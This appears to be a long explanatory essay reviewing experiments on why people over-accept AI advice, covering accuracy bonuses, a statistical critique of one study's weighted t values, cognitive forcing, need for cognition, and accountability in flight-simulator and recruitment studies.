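Under the acceptance rule, a person accepts an AI that is less accurate than they are by up to c/(g + b), the effort cost divided by the stakes. Now suppose that a right answer earns an extra payment, *s*, if the person worked it out alone. The person gets this payment only when right, so on average it adds P(own answer right) × s to the value of solving. Accepting is then the better choice when

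P(AI right) ≥ P(own answer right) − [c − P(own answer right) × s]/(g + b)

The expected bonus offsets the effort cost inside the brackets. The two cancel when

s = c/P(own answer right)

With a bonus of this size, the person accepts only an AI that is at least as accurate as they are.

The person in the earlier example is right 70% of the time, and thinking costs them 2 cents, so the bonus should be 2/0.7, or about 2.9 cents, whatever the stakes. Raising the stakes from 10 cents to a dollar costs far more and still leaves a small incentive to accept the AI's advice.

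A bonus can also be too large. With 10 cents at stake and a bonus of 5 cents, the threshold rises to 0.85, and the person turns down an AI that is right 80% of the time. But someone who finds thinking equally tiring and is right only 40% of the time without the AI would need exactly 5 cents. The right bonus depends on each person's effort and unaided accuracy, and an employer can't easily observe either.

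The formula also holds only if people who choose to solve a problem solve it themselves. If they can enter the AI's answer and claim it as their own, copying earns the bonus too. The choice between copying and solving then follows the original rule, with *s* added to the reward. In the example, the handicap is 2/12.9, or about 0.16, compared with 0.20 without a bonus, so most of the benefit is gone.

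### Thirty distorted images

Holstein and colleagues gave 180 Americans five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. Each image appeared with the AI's answer, its confidence (very low, low, high or very high) and any bonus on offer. Participants could follow the AI or solve the image themselves, which opened a screen with 16 categories and hid the AI's answer. The time limit discouraged effort on any one image, because it left less time for the others. The AI was right on about half the images. The researchers expected people to be about as accurate as the AI overall, but to get different images right.

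Each of the three pay schemes had 60 participants and a maximum bonus of £1.80. The table shows the pay for a right answer.

| Scheme | Followed the AI | Chose to solve |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | 6p |
| Bonus on every image | 3p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus, AI unsure (15 images) | 3p | 9p |
| Targeted bonus, AI confident (15 images) | 3p | 3p |

The researchers halved the basic reward in both bonus schemes to keep the maximum pay equal. Compared with no bonus, a bonus on every image therefore left the pay for solving an image without the AI unchanged and halved the pay for accepting the AI's answer. People might respond differently if an employer added a bonus to their existing wages.

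The bonus on every image was probably too generous as well. The researchers chose its size so that solving everything and accepting everything would pay the same, assuming that people needed 20 seconds to solve an image and so had time for only 15. People in this group finished about 27 images, although they chose to solve most of them. (Some of them were copying, which is quicker.)

### Less acceptance, but more copying

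| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| – where people beat the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| – where the AI beat people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |

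Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance of the AI's answers, but the largest falls were on images where the AI outperformed people and accepting its answers was sensible. On images where people outperformed the AI, participants had accepted only 22% of its answers to begin with, so there was less to gain from reducing acceptance.

On the images where the AI was better, people's accuracy was 81% without a bonus, 84% with a bonus on every image and 87% with the targeted bonus. It should have fallen if they had really been ignoring good advice. Many people probably chose to solve the image themselves, then picked the category the AI had just shown them and collected the bonus. Several participants described doing this.

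These percentages are upper limits on how often people deliberately copied the AI. People with no bonus to collect also chose to solve and then gave the AI's answer 17% of the time, presumably because they had looked at the image and agreed. Those with a bonus chose to solve many more images, including ones the AI got right, so honest agreement would have become more common too. But the comments show that some copying was deliberate, and the bonus was an obvious incentive for it. The targeted bonus gave people less reason to copy, because it applied only where the AI was unsure and its answer was probably wrong.

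In the targeted group, which was offered a bonus only when the AI was unsure, people accepted 10% of the AI's answers when the bonus was available and 45% when it wasn't. Holstein and colleagues attribute the difference to the bonus, but people would have accepted fewer of the unsure answers even without it.

Compared with the group without a bonus, the group offered the targeted bonus was 1.3 percentage points more accurate on images with the bonus and 1.0 points more accurate on the rest. Only the first gain was statistically significant, so the researchers treat the second as chance. They also argue that the bonus improved accuracy only where it was on offer, which would mean that it directed effort to the right images. But the two gains are so similar that they are poor evidence that the bonus worked on some images and not on others.

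The targeted bonus also made the task more tiring. On a standard questionnaire about mental load, people offered it scored about 0.4 points higher than the 4.2 average without a bonus, while a bonus on every image made almost no difference. Perhaps it was tiring to decide for each image whether the bonus was worth the effort. In five minutes, people with the targeted bonus finished 23.6 images on average, compared with 25.4 without a bonus and 26.9 with a bonus on every image. Multiplying by accuracy gives about 15, 16 and 17 right answers, respectively. An employer who cared about output would therefore have had no reason to prefer the targeted bonus, although the difference between it and no bonus could be due to chance.

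### Why the t values are too large

The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by 1 percentage point, which is 0.087 standard deviations. To judge whether such a difference could be chance, researchers often calculate a *t value*, the difference divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 usually count as statistically significant. For two groups of *n* people each,

t ≈ difference in standard deviations × √(n/2)

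With 60 people per group, √(n/2) is about 5.5, so the t value should be near 0.5, but the paper reports 5.0. The bonus on every image lowered accuracy by 0.101 standard deviations, so its t value should be about −0.6 rather than the reported −6.0.

The weighting described in the appendix can explain the discrepancy. Participants finished different numbers of images, so the researchers gave more weight to those whose accuracy they could estimate more precisely. Each person's weight was

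number of images finished/[share right × (1 − share right)]

Someone who finished 25 images and got 64% right has a weight of 25/(0.64 × 0.36), or about 109. *Weights in statistics* (2020) explains that weights can describe either how precise each observation is, in which case only their ratios matter, or how many identical observations each one stands for. Both kinds give the same average but different standard errors. If a program takes these weights as counts, it treats each participant as about 110 people and each group of 60 as about 6,600. The formula then gives t values of 5.0 and −5.8, almost exactly the published ones.

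Holstein and colleagues don't name their software, but the mistake is easy to make. The documentation for statsmodels, a Python statistics package, warns that its weighted t-test assumes the weights add up to the sample size.

Each group gave only about 1,500 answers, so 6,600 is too many even if every answer is counted separately. The answers shouldn't be counted separately, because the researchers assigned pay schemes to people rather than to individual answers. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the "experimental unit" as the smallest thing that can independently receive a treatment. The sample size is the number of these units, which here is 60 people per group.

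With that sample size, the 1-point gain in overall accuracy is uncertain by about 4 points in either direction, so the targeted bonus may have helped a little, done nothing or done some harm. The 7.4-point gain on images where people beat the AI is more promising. But its t value should be about 1.4, not the published 9.7, so it could easily be due to chance. A new experiment would need about 250 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of that size.

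The fall in acceptance remains after the correction. Its t values shrink from 133 and 97 to about 9 and 7 (ignoring the sign), still far too large to be chance. The exact percentages are less reliable because the weighting also distorts them, letting people who always or never accepted dominate the averages. A person who accepts one answer in 25 gets a weight of about 650, compared with about 100 for someone who accepts half. The formula would give an infinite weight to someone who never accepts, so the researchers used 125% of the largest finite weight in the group before trimming the extremes.

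As a result, the published overall acceptance rate with a bonus on every image (13.0%) is oddly lower than the rate for any of the three image types (15%, 18% and 30%). Simple averages across the three types give acceptance rates of about 48% without a bonus, 21% with a bonus on every image and 33% with the targeted bonus. These averages are rough because they combine weighted figures and assume that the types were equally common. Still, the true falls were probably closer to 27 points with a bonus on every image and 15 with the targeted bonus than to the published 37 and 31.

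Weights of this kind are questionable even when the software handles them properly. Nyaga and Arbyn (2024) discuss their use in combining medical studies in *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data*. They call it a "fundamental flaw" to treat estimated precision as known, which makes results look more certain than they are.

### Could an employer run such a scheme?

A targeted bonus requires an AI with well-calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Holstein and colleagues adjusted their AI's confidence ratings and chose the images to come close to this. If an employer's AI were sometimes confidently wrong, the employer would offer no bonus for catching those errors.

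The employer also has to find out which answers were right. Holstein and colleagues suggest medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as suitable fields, because organisations there record individual decisions and can observe the outcomes over time. They expect more trouble where quality is subjective, results take years or staff earn a fixed salary. Even in the suitable fields, a bonus that arrives months after a decision may motivate people less than one displayed beside the image. The effect of pay on people's interest in the work also matters, because the scheme would run for years instead of five minutes.

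An employer could discourage copying by showing only the AI's confidence until the person chooses whether to follow the AI or work alone. Participants in the experiment saw the AI's answer before choosing, so they only had to remember it to copy it. Hiding the answer would not stop anyone from asking another chatbot, though.

Another approach is to pay for the part of the work that AI does badly. AICPA & CIMA's *Rethinking incentives in the age of AI* (2026), an article from a professional body for accountants, describes experiments in which professionals worked with AI on ideas. When rewarded for originality, they used the AI to develop directions they had helped define, whereas when rewarded for overall quality, they used it more for editing. Paying for originality avoids having to police who used the AI, but it doesn't help with a task such as reading a scan, where the AI and the person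 are trying to give the same answer.

Paying for accuracy alone becomes impractical as AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the "human-AI contracting paradox" in research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose a check takes effort a worker values at 2 cents and always catches an error. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking is worthwhile for the worker only if a right answer earns at least 20 cents more than a wrong one. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the difference must be at least 2 dollars, and at 0.1% it must be at least 20 dollars. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that under every payment rule based only on accuracy, including bonuses for high scores and random spot checks, the required pay grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. It may grow more slowly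 than in this example.

A bonus for answering without the AI doesn't depend on the AI's error rate in the same way, but it pays people to redo work that the AI nearly always gets right. Copying also becomes more attractive as the AI improves, because people who copy its answer get the bonus whenever it is right.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The employer shows a wrong AI answer on a small share of tasks and pays a bonus to anyone who corrects it, so copying earns nothing on these tasks. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a bonus of 40 cents makes a 2-cent check worthwhile however reliable the AI is, and costs the employer at most 2 cents per task on average. The employer already knows the right answers to the planted tasks, so it doesn't have to wait for outcomes or rely on the AI's stated confidence. Workers might learn to recognise the planted errors, but the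 employer can reuse the AI's past mistakes, which are hard to spot without checking.

So far, Yin and colleagues have tested the scheme only in simulations, using survey and protein data. Their simulated workers respond to pay exactly as the theory assumes, and checking never leads them to reject a correct answer. Real workers who expect planted errors might also reject more correct answers, as the slower participants tended to do in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment.

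## Enjoyment of thinking and interest in the task

An employer who pays people to check AI advice has to keep paying, but people who enjoy checking might do it without being paid. Under the acceptance rule, people who enjoy thinking should be harder to persuade, whether the AI is right or wrong. Experiments give this some support, but the differences between people who enjoy thinking more and those who enjoy it less are mostly small, and some studies found none. Researchers know much less about whether making a task more interesting leads people to check more.

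Petty and Cacioppo introduced the need for cognition questionnaire in 1982. People rate how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. Agreeing with some statements, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun", lowers the score. The original version had 34 statements, but researchers who study AI advice often use only four or six. They then usually split participants at the median, which puts someone just above the middle in the same group as someone at the top. The statements are also about thinking in general, and a person who loves chess can still dislike reading a lease.

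### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether people overrely less on an AI's advice when something makes them think before they see it, and whether this depends on need for cognition. For each photo of a meal, 199 Mechanical Turk workers had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and what to use instead. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrates.

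In two versions of the task, the AI's suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three other versions used what the researchers call cognitive forcing. Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without it. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all the meals, forcing made no clear difference to accuracy.

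The researchers then split participants at the median score on a four-statement version of the questionnaire. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong.

| Need for cognition | Suggestion | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI | Picked another wrong ingredient | Right ingredient and best replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Immediate | 8% | 77% | 16% | 2% |
| High | With forcing | 29% | 57% | 15% | 11% |
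| Low | Immediate | 9% | 50% | 38% | 3% |
| Low | With forcing | 26% | 37% | 39% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing was most helpful to people who enjoy thinking. In the last column, high scorers gained 9 percentage points and low scorers gained 3, and only the first gain was statistically significant. That difference in significance doesn't show that the gains differ, and the researchers didn't test whether they do. Based on the published standard errors, the 6-point gap is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction. On finding the right ingredient, which required noticing the AI's mistake, high scorers gained 21 points and low scorers gained 17, and both gains were significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that forcing helps people catch errors, but weak evidence that it helps high scorers more.

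When the suggestion appeared immediately, enjoyment of thinking did not protect people from wrong advice. High and low scorers both found the right ingredient about as rarely as someone picking at random from a list of ten, and high scorers followed wrong advice much more often. Low scorers were not necessarily more careful, since they made more mistakes of their own. Perhaps some of them were hardly looking, and someone who picks carelessly will seldom agree with the AI. Across all the meals, high scorers got both choices right 44% of the time, compared with 23% for low scorers.

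The high scorers also disliked the forcing. On five-point scales, their ratings of trust in the AI and of wanting to use the system frequently were both about 0.3 points lower with forcing than without it. The low scorers' ratings hardly changed. People who enjoy thinking may still resent having a computer control when they do it.

### Later experiments disagree

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports a similar pattern. Besides the 264 people who looked for shortest paths, 210 corrected spelling and grammar in short texts with an AI's suggestions. Participants saw a full explanation, a partial one designed to make them think, or none. Full explanations reduced overreliance more than partial ones did, and people with a high need for cognition benefited more from the explanations and performed better. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*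 (2026) describes these results as similar to those of the meal experiment and treats them as a warning that designs meant to make people reason independently won't work equally well for everyone.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that, on their hard mazes, how much people enjoyed thinking did not predict how much the AI's explanations reduced their overreliance. Cau and Spano (2025) report in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* that Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected the mazes were so hard that even people who like to think relied on the AI. The highlighted path may instead have made checking so easy that people didn't need to enjoy thinking to do it.

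Cau and Spano asked 288 people to decide whether to approve eight loan applications. Most participants saw predictions from an AI that was right on five of the eight, and two-thirds of the participants also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Among people who saw explanations, the difference in accuracy between those with a high need for cognition and the rest was close to zero, give or take about 5 percentage points. The two groups also found the decisions about equally difficult.

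Both high and low scorers ranked the applicant's details first, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction and stated confidence last. The researchers had expected only the high scorers to value the explanation above the prediction and confidence. Cau and Spano suggest that the trait may matter less as tasks become more complex.

Combining right and wrong advice in one accuracy score could also hide an effect. Suppose high scorers are harder to persuade and reject an extra 10% of the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. On average, they would get 0.3 more applications right among the three where the AI was wrong, and 0.5 fewer among the five where it was right. Their total would fall by only 0.2 out of eight, which is probably too small a difference for an experiment of this size to detect.

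Alternatively, the trait may affect whether people ask for advice more than what they do with it. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people with a higher need for cognition opened the chat less often and scored better when the assistant was wrong. Once they had consulted it, though, they were not reliably less likely to follow its advice. The people deciding on loans could not choose whether to consult the AI, because its prediction was on the screen from the start.

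Earlier evidence for this idea is mixed. Cau and Spano describe a study of music recommendations in which people had to open the explanations themselves. The explanations made low scorers more confident in their playlists and high scorers less confident. When the same researchers always displayed the explanations, the trait made no difference. Cau and Spano also let people choose whether to open explanations in an experiment on job applications, but they found no differences between high and low scorers in accuracy or overreliance.

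### Resisting an AI's arguments

The trait can matter even when people can't avoid the advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had psychology students answer 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. The students then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the AI which answer to argue for, sometimes the wrong one.

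Across three experiments, students with a higher need for cognition were harder to persuade. For each standard deviation on the scale, roughly the gap between an average student and one who scores higher than five in six, students were about 4 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer, and their confidence moved about 4 points less. Need for cognition was one of ten traits on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion, and the only one that still predicted either outcome after the researchers corrected for testing all ten. After that correction, the link with confidence was clear, but the link with changing answers was borderline.

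Students who said they knew more about a subject gave more accurate answers at first, but the AI persuaded them about as often as it persuaded the others. Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting the AI required working through fluent, dense arguments, which people who dislike thinking may have been unwilling to do. But the 4-point figure covers both right and wrong arguments, so it shows that people who enjoy thinking were harder to persuade, not that they were better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

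Need for cognition also mattered much less than feedback. In the third experiment, some students discussed four questions with an AI that was wrong every time. The AI then tried to talk them out of a correct answer they were very confident in. It succeeded 48% of the time with students who had received no feedback on the earlier questions, and 21% of the time with those who had. That 27-point difference is about seven times the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in need for cognition. An employer who wants people to resist bad AI advice would probably gain more by telling them when the AI has been wrong than by hiring people who enjoy thinking.

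### Careful readers and people who defer

*Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studied people's decision-making habits rather than their enjoyment of thinking. It used an established questionnaire whose measures include vigilance and buckpassing. Vigilant people gather information thoroughly before they decide. Buckpassers leave decisions to others and agree with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me."

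The 810 participants, volunteers from 69 countries, each judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths, such as the myth that pregnant women should eat for two. They could answer straight away or click to see ChatGPT's verdict, and then click again to see its reasons. ChatGPT was wrong on four of the ten statements, and the researchers warned participants that it could be wrong. The researchers also asked them to imagine that their answers would go into a pamphlet for a children's health organisation.

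More vigilant people spent slightly longer reading the AI's reasons when they opened them, about 1.2 seconds for each standard deviation of vigilance, compared with an average reading time of 14 seconds. Vigilance did not predict whether people opened the verdict or the reasons.

Buckpassers spent less time on the reasons, by about the same margin. They also looked at the AI's verdict more often, with the strongest buckpassers viewing it for 33% of the statements and the weakest for 25%. That link became statistically borderline once the researchers accounted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI. In the strongest group, 20% said they had relied on the AI most or all of the time, compared with 12% in the weakest. Mei and colleagues suggest that buckpassers find decisions stressful and have little confidence in their own judgement, so they welcome the quick relief of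 an answer. The acceptance rule counts mental strain as part of the effort of thinking, so under that rule thinking takes more effort for buckpassers.

These habits made little difference to accuracy. The strongest buckpassers judged 68% of the statements correctly and the weakest 71%. The gap was larger between answers people gave after looking at the AI's verdict and answers they gave without it.

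| | Right answers after looking at the verdict | Right answers without looking |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90% | 84% |
| AI wrong | 23% | 57% |

With six right verdicts and four wrong ones, these figures imply an average score of about 63% for someone who always looks and 73% for someone who never does. But ChatGPT's original answers were wrong on only three of the 30 statements in the full set, and the researchers reversed six others to create more errors. If the AI had been wrong only one time in ten, the same figures would imply about 83% for looking and 81% for not looking. Buckpassing would then have done no harm. (The comparison is rough, because people probably looked when they were unsure.)

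Curiosity about a quiz evidently doesn't guarantee much interest in checking the answers. Mei and colleagues' volunteers were unpaid and took part to learn about their decision-making style and their knowledge of food. Mei and colleagues describe them as intrinsically motivated, but the volunteers opened the AI's reasons for only 23% of the statements, and about half of them agreed with the AI every time they looked at its verdict.

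### Competence, autonomy and relatedness

Need for cognition changes little over time, so an employer can do little more than select people who have it. Interest in a particular task is easier to influence. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that people are more intrinsically motivated when an activity meets their needs for competence (doing something well or getting better at it), autonomy (acting by choice) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). AI advice could support or undermine all three. For example, a tenant may feel more competent after a chatbot explains a clause in a lease, but won't learn anything about leases from a bare answer.

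Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether the form and timing of an explanation affect what people learn and how they feel. The 628 participants chose which exercise to recommend. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons for the AI's choice, while a contrastive explanation covers only the differences between that choice and an alternative. In the main version, the alternative was the answer a model of human choices predicted people would give, so the explanation could correct a likely mistake before people made it.

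People who saw contrastive explanations improved their skills more than people who saw ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Another group had to choose first and then saw a comparison between the AI's choice and their own. They learned about as much and decided about as accurately as the group that saw the contrast before choosing, but they felt less competent, less autonomous and less connected to the AI.

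The timing that made people feel more competent and autonomous did not clearly improve their decisions, which weakens the idea that people will decide better if a tool meets these needs. Choosing first was also one of the forcing methods in the meal experiment, where forcing reduced overreliance but made the high scorers like the system less. So a design can make people more careful or make the task more pleasant without doing both. Feeling more competent and autonomous may still matter over months of use if it determines whether people keep using the more demanding tool, but this experiment was too short to show that.

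People also differ in what kind of help they find engaging. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to build a portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old from 31 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares. Each participant used two AI assistants in random order. One recommended funds to buy or sell. The other commented on weaknesses in a plan the participant had written, usually without naming funds to buy.

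| | Recommendations | Comments on own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Funds examined | 13 | 20 |
| Confident in their decision | 18 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Satisfied after seeing the results | 9 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 of 21 | 10 of 21 |

The assistant that commented on people's plans led them to examine more funds. They also took longer, but most of the extra time went on writing the plan. People were more confident when given recommendations, but fewer were satisfied once they saw how their portfolio had performed in the simulated market. Reicherts and colleagues suggest this mismatch may be a form of overreliance. Alternatively, people may have felt less responsible for the recommended trades and blamed the assistant when those trades went badly.

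Participants who preferred the recommendations found them convenient and easy to act on. Those who preferred the comments often said they felt more in control, and one said that with the recommendations they had "thought about it even a bit less". But some participants had the opposite experience. One found the recommendations more work because they had to check every point, whereas comments on a plan they had already thought through needed only a quick look.

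Reicherts and colleagues conclude that users fall into two groups, one that wants ready-made advice and one that wants to stay involved. They based this on interviews, so we don't know whether need for cognition would predict who belongs to which group. The even split between the groups is a poor estimate of the proportions among all users, because the study had only 21 participants, many of them from the researchers' own networks. The study does show that some people can find a design intended to support autonomy a chore.

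Involvement also made some participants less open to criticism. Those who had thought hard about their plan tended to keep it, and one recalled "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". Petty and Cacioppo warned about this kind of biased scrutiny. Because of it, an interested person may read all of the AI's advice without learning from it.

In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that people produced better work with generative AI but were less interested in the work they did afterwards. If this also happens over years in ordinary jobs, the people who use AI most may become the least inclined to check it.

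### Whether pay and interest add up

In the acceptance rule, pay and interest can partly substitute for each other. Suppose two people are each right 70% of the time, but one would pay up to 2 cents to avoid the effort of solving a problem, and the other would pay up to 2 cents for the fun of solving it. The table shows how accurate an AI must be before each accepts its answer.

| At stake | Thinking costs 2 cents | Thinking is worth 2 cents |
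|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 50% | 90% |
| 1 dollar | 68% | 72% |

Raising the stakes shrinks the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't from 40 percentage points to 4. Enjoyment of thinking should therefore matter less as the stakes rise.

The evidence fits this only loosely. Need for cognition made a difference among students who argued with an AI and earned nothing for right answers, but not among people who judged loan applications and earned 12 pence for each right decision. However, the tasks, participants and measures of success also differed, and neither experiment varied the pay. The pay for the loan decisions was also small, at less than a pound for all eight.

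The rule also treats enjoyment as fixed, but self-determination theory predicts that pay can change it. People who see a bonus as an attempt to control them feel less autonomous and lose interest, while those who see it as recognition of good work feel more competent and may become more interested. A bonus for checking AI advice could have either effect, depending on how the employer presents it.

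If a bonus destroys someone's interest in the task, it can backfire even while the employer is paying it. Suppose the person who enjoys thinking has 10 cents at stake, and a bonus doubles this to 20 cents but turns the 2 cents of fun into 2 cents of effort. The threshold falls from 90% to 60%, so the person accepts more of the AI's answers. If the employer then withdraws the bonus and the enjoyment doesn't return, the threshold falls to 50%. The bonus experiments in the earlier sections would probably have missed a slow loss of interest, because they measured how people behaved while the money was on offer.

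Most of the evidence on interest and AI advice is correlational. People with a high need for cognition may also be more educated, more skilled or more attentive, as the careless mistakes in the meal experiment suggest. The experiments with contrastive explanations and investment assistants changed the situation, but they mainly measured learning, decisions and feelings rather than whether people checked the advice against another source. A direct test would make the same task more interesting for a randomly chosen group, for example by letting them choose their topics, and record whether participants in each group open the source behind each answer. Offering a bonus to half of each group would show whether pay adds to interest or replaces it.

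## Responsibility and reputation

A tenant who doesn't enjoy reading leases may still read one carefully because a mistake would cost the flatmates money and have to be explained to them. Psychologists began testing this kind of accountability with automated advice in the 1990s, mostly in flight simulators. Accountability made students more careful but had no clear effect on professional pilots. Concern for reputation can also do harm, because people sometimes reject good advice to avoid being seen following it.

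### Omission and commission errors

In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two mistakes that people make with automated aids. An *omission error* is failing to notice a problem because the aid didn't flag it. A *commission error* is following the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. Commission errors are a form of overreliance. Omission errors involve no advice to accept, but the person treats the lack of a warning as a sign that all is well.

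In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students flew a simplified flight simulator. They had to use a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target and, at the same time, press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

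Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They got about 11 more right than the others on the events the aid handled correctly and about 6 fewer on the other 12.

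The students did not, on average, have too much faith in the aid. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underrated its instructions by about as much. (Trust mattered to some extent. According to the report's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors, although the text states the reverse.)

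Students who agreed that the aid allowed them to "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They gave these answers after flying, so some of them may have been explaining away mistakes they had noticed.

If people relax because a machine shares the work, a human partner might not help either. Skitka compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs, in which the second student helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals.

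Instructions to check also had little effect. Students who learned that they *could* verify the aid's instructions obeyed an average of 3.8 of the six wrong ones, and those who learned they *must* obeyed 3.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no clear difference. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. They obeyed 2.6 wrong instructions, significantly fewer than either of the other groups, but missed as many unannounced events.

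### Accountable students and accountable pilots

People who are responsible for verifying an aid's instructions may never have to tell anyone how they did it. Wilkins (2019) makes the same distinction between responsibility and accountability in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in a later flight simulation. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more and were less likely to follow it blindly. Both kinds of accountability gave students a reason to catch the aid's mistakes. Someone accountable only for their skill with the joystick would have less reason to look at the gauges.

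By contrast, imposing accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots' performance when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly simulated flights in a "glass cockpit", which has computer displays and extensive automation. But some pilots reported feeling accountable of their own accord for their performance and for how they used the automation. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that pilots and students who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was working correctly, and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes a similar pattern.

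The result for pilots who felt accountable is much weaker evidence than an experiment would be. The researchers found it in a post hoc (unplanned) analysis, and anyone who makes enough comparisons will eventually find a difference by chance. It is also only a correlation, since a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments without the feeling causing the checking. An airline therefore can't conclude that making its pilots feel accountable would lead them to check more.

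Perhaps the imposed accountability had so little effect on pilots because they already have plenty, whereas students start with almost none. Pilots are used to answering for flights with passengers on board, and having to answer for a simulated flight may not add much.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports another experiment in which accountability helped students. The 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, where a mistake could mean firing on their own side. Their decision aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more errors than those with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

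Accountability should help most when the aid is poor, because a person who checks has more mistakes to catch. An aid that is right 60% of the time makes twice as many mistakes as one that is right 80% of the time. But with 52 students in four groups, each group had only about 13, and chance can easily hide a difference between groups that small.

### A warning or a reminder

Kupfer and colleagues tested whether a few sentences of instruction could make people check an AI's ratings of job applicants. Following the elaboration likelihood model, they expected people to think more carefully if they knew the system made errors or felt responsible for the decision.

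The study's 93 participants, mostly psychology students, pretended to be recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. Five of the ten were better suited than the rest. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. The ratings screen didn't show these mistakes, so participants had to open the applicants' own pages to find them.

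Some participants got only basic instructions. Others also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. The rest read instead that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Reminded of responsibility |
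|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right applicants chosen (out of 5), first job | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Right applicants chosen (out of 5), second job | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Own rating of their decisions (out of 5) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The warning led people to open more pages. For the first job, they opened statistically significantly more detailed pages. For the second, the clear increase was in transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. People who got the warning also rated their decisions more highly than people who got basic instructions, but they did not choose significantly better applicants.

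There was little room for improvement, since people with basic instructions already chose more than four of the five right applicants on average. The warning also doesn't seem to have made people spend longer checking. For the first job, the average times in *Check the box!* add up to just under four minutes on the applicants' pages and transcripts for people who got the warning, and just over five minutes for people with basic instructions. For the second job, the two groups spent about the same time. So the warning may have led people to skim more pages.

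Participants who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. As with the pilots, this may only mean that careful people both check more and decide better. The warning led people to open more pages, but their choices didn't improve.

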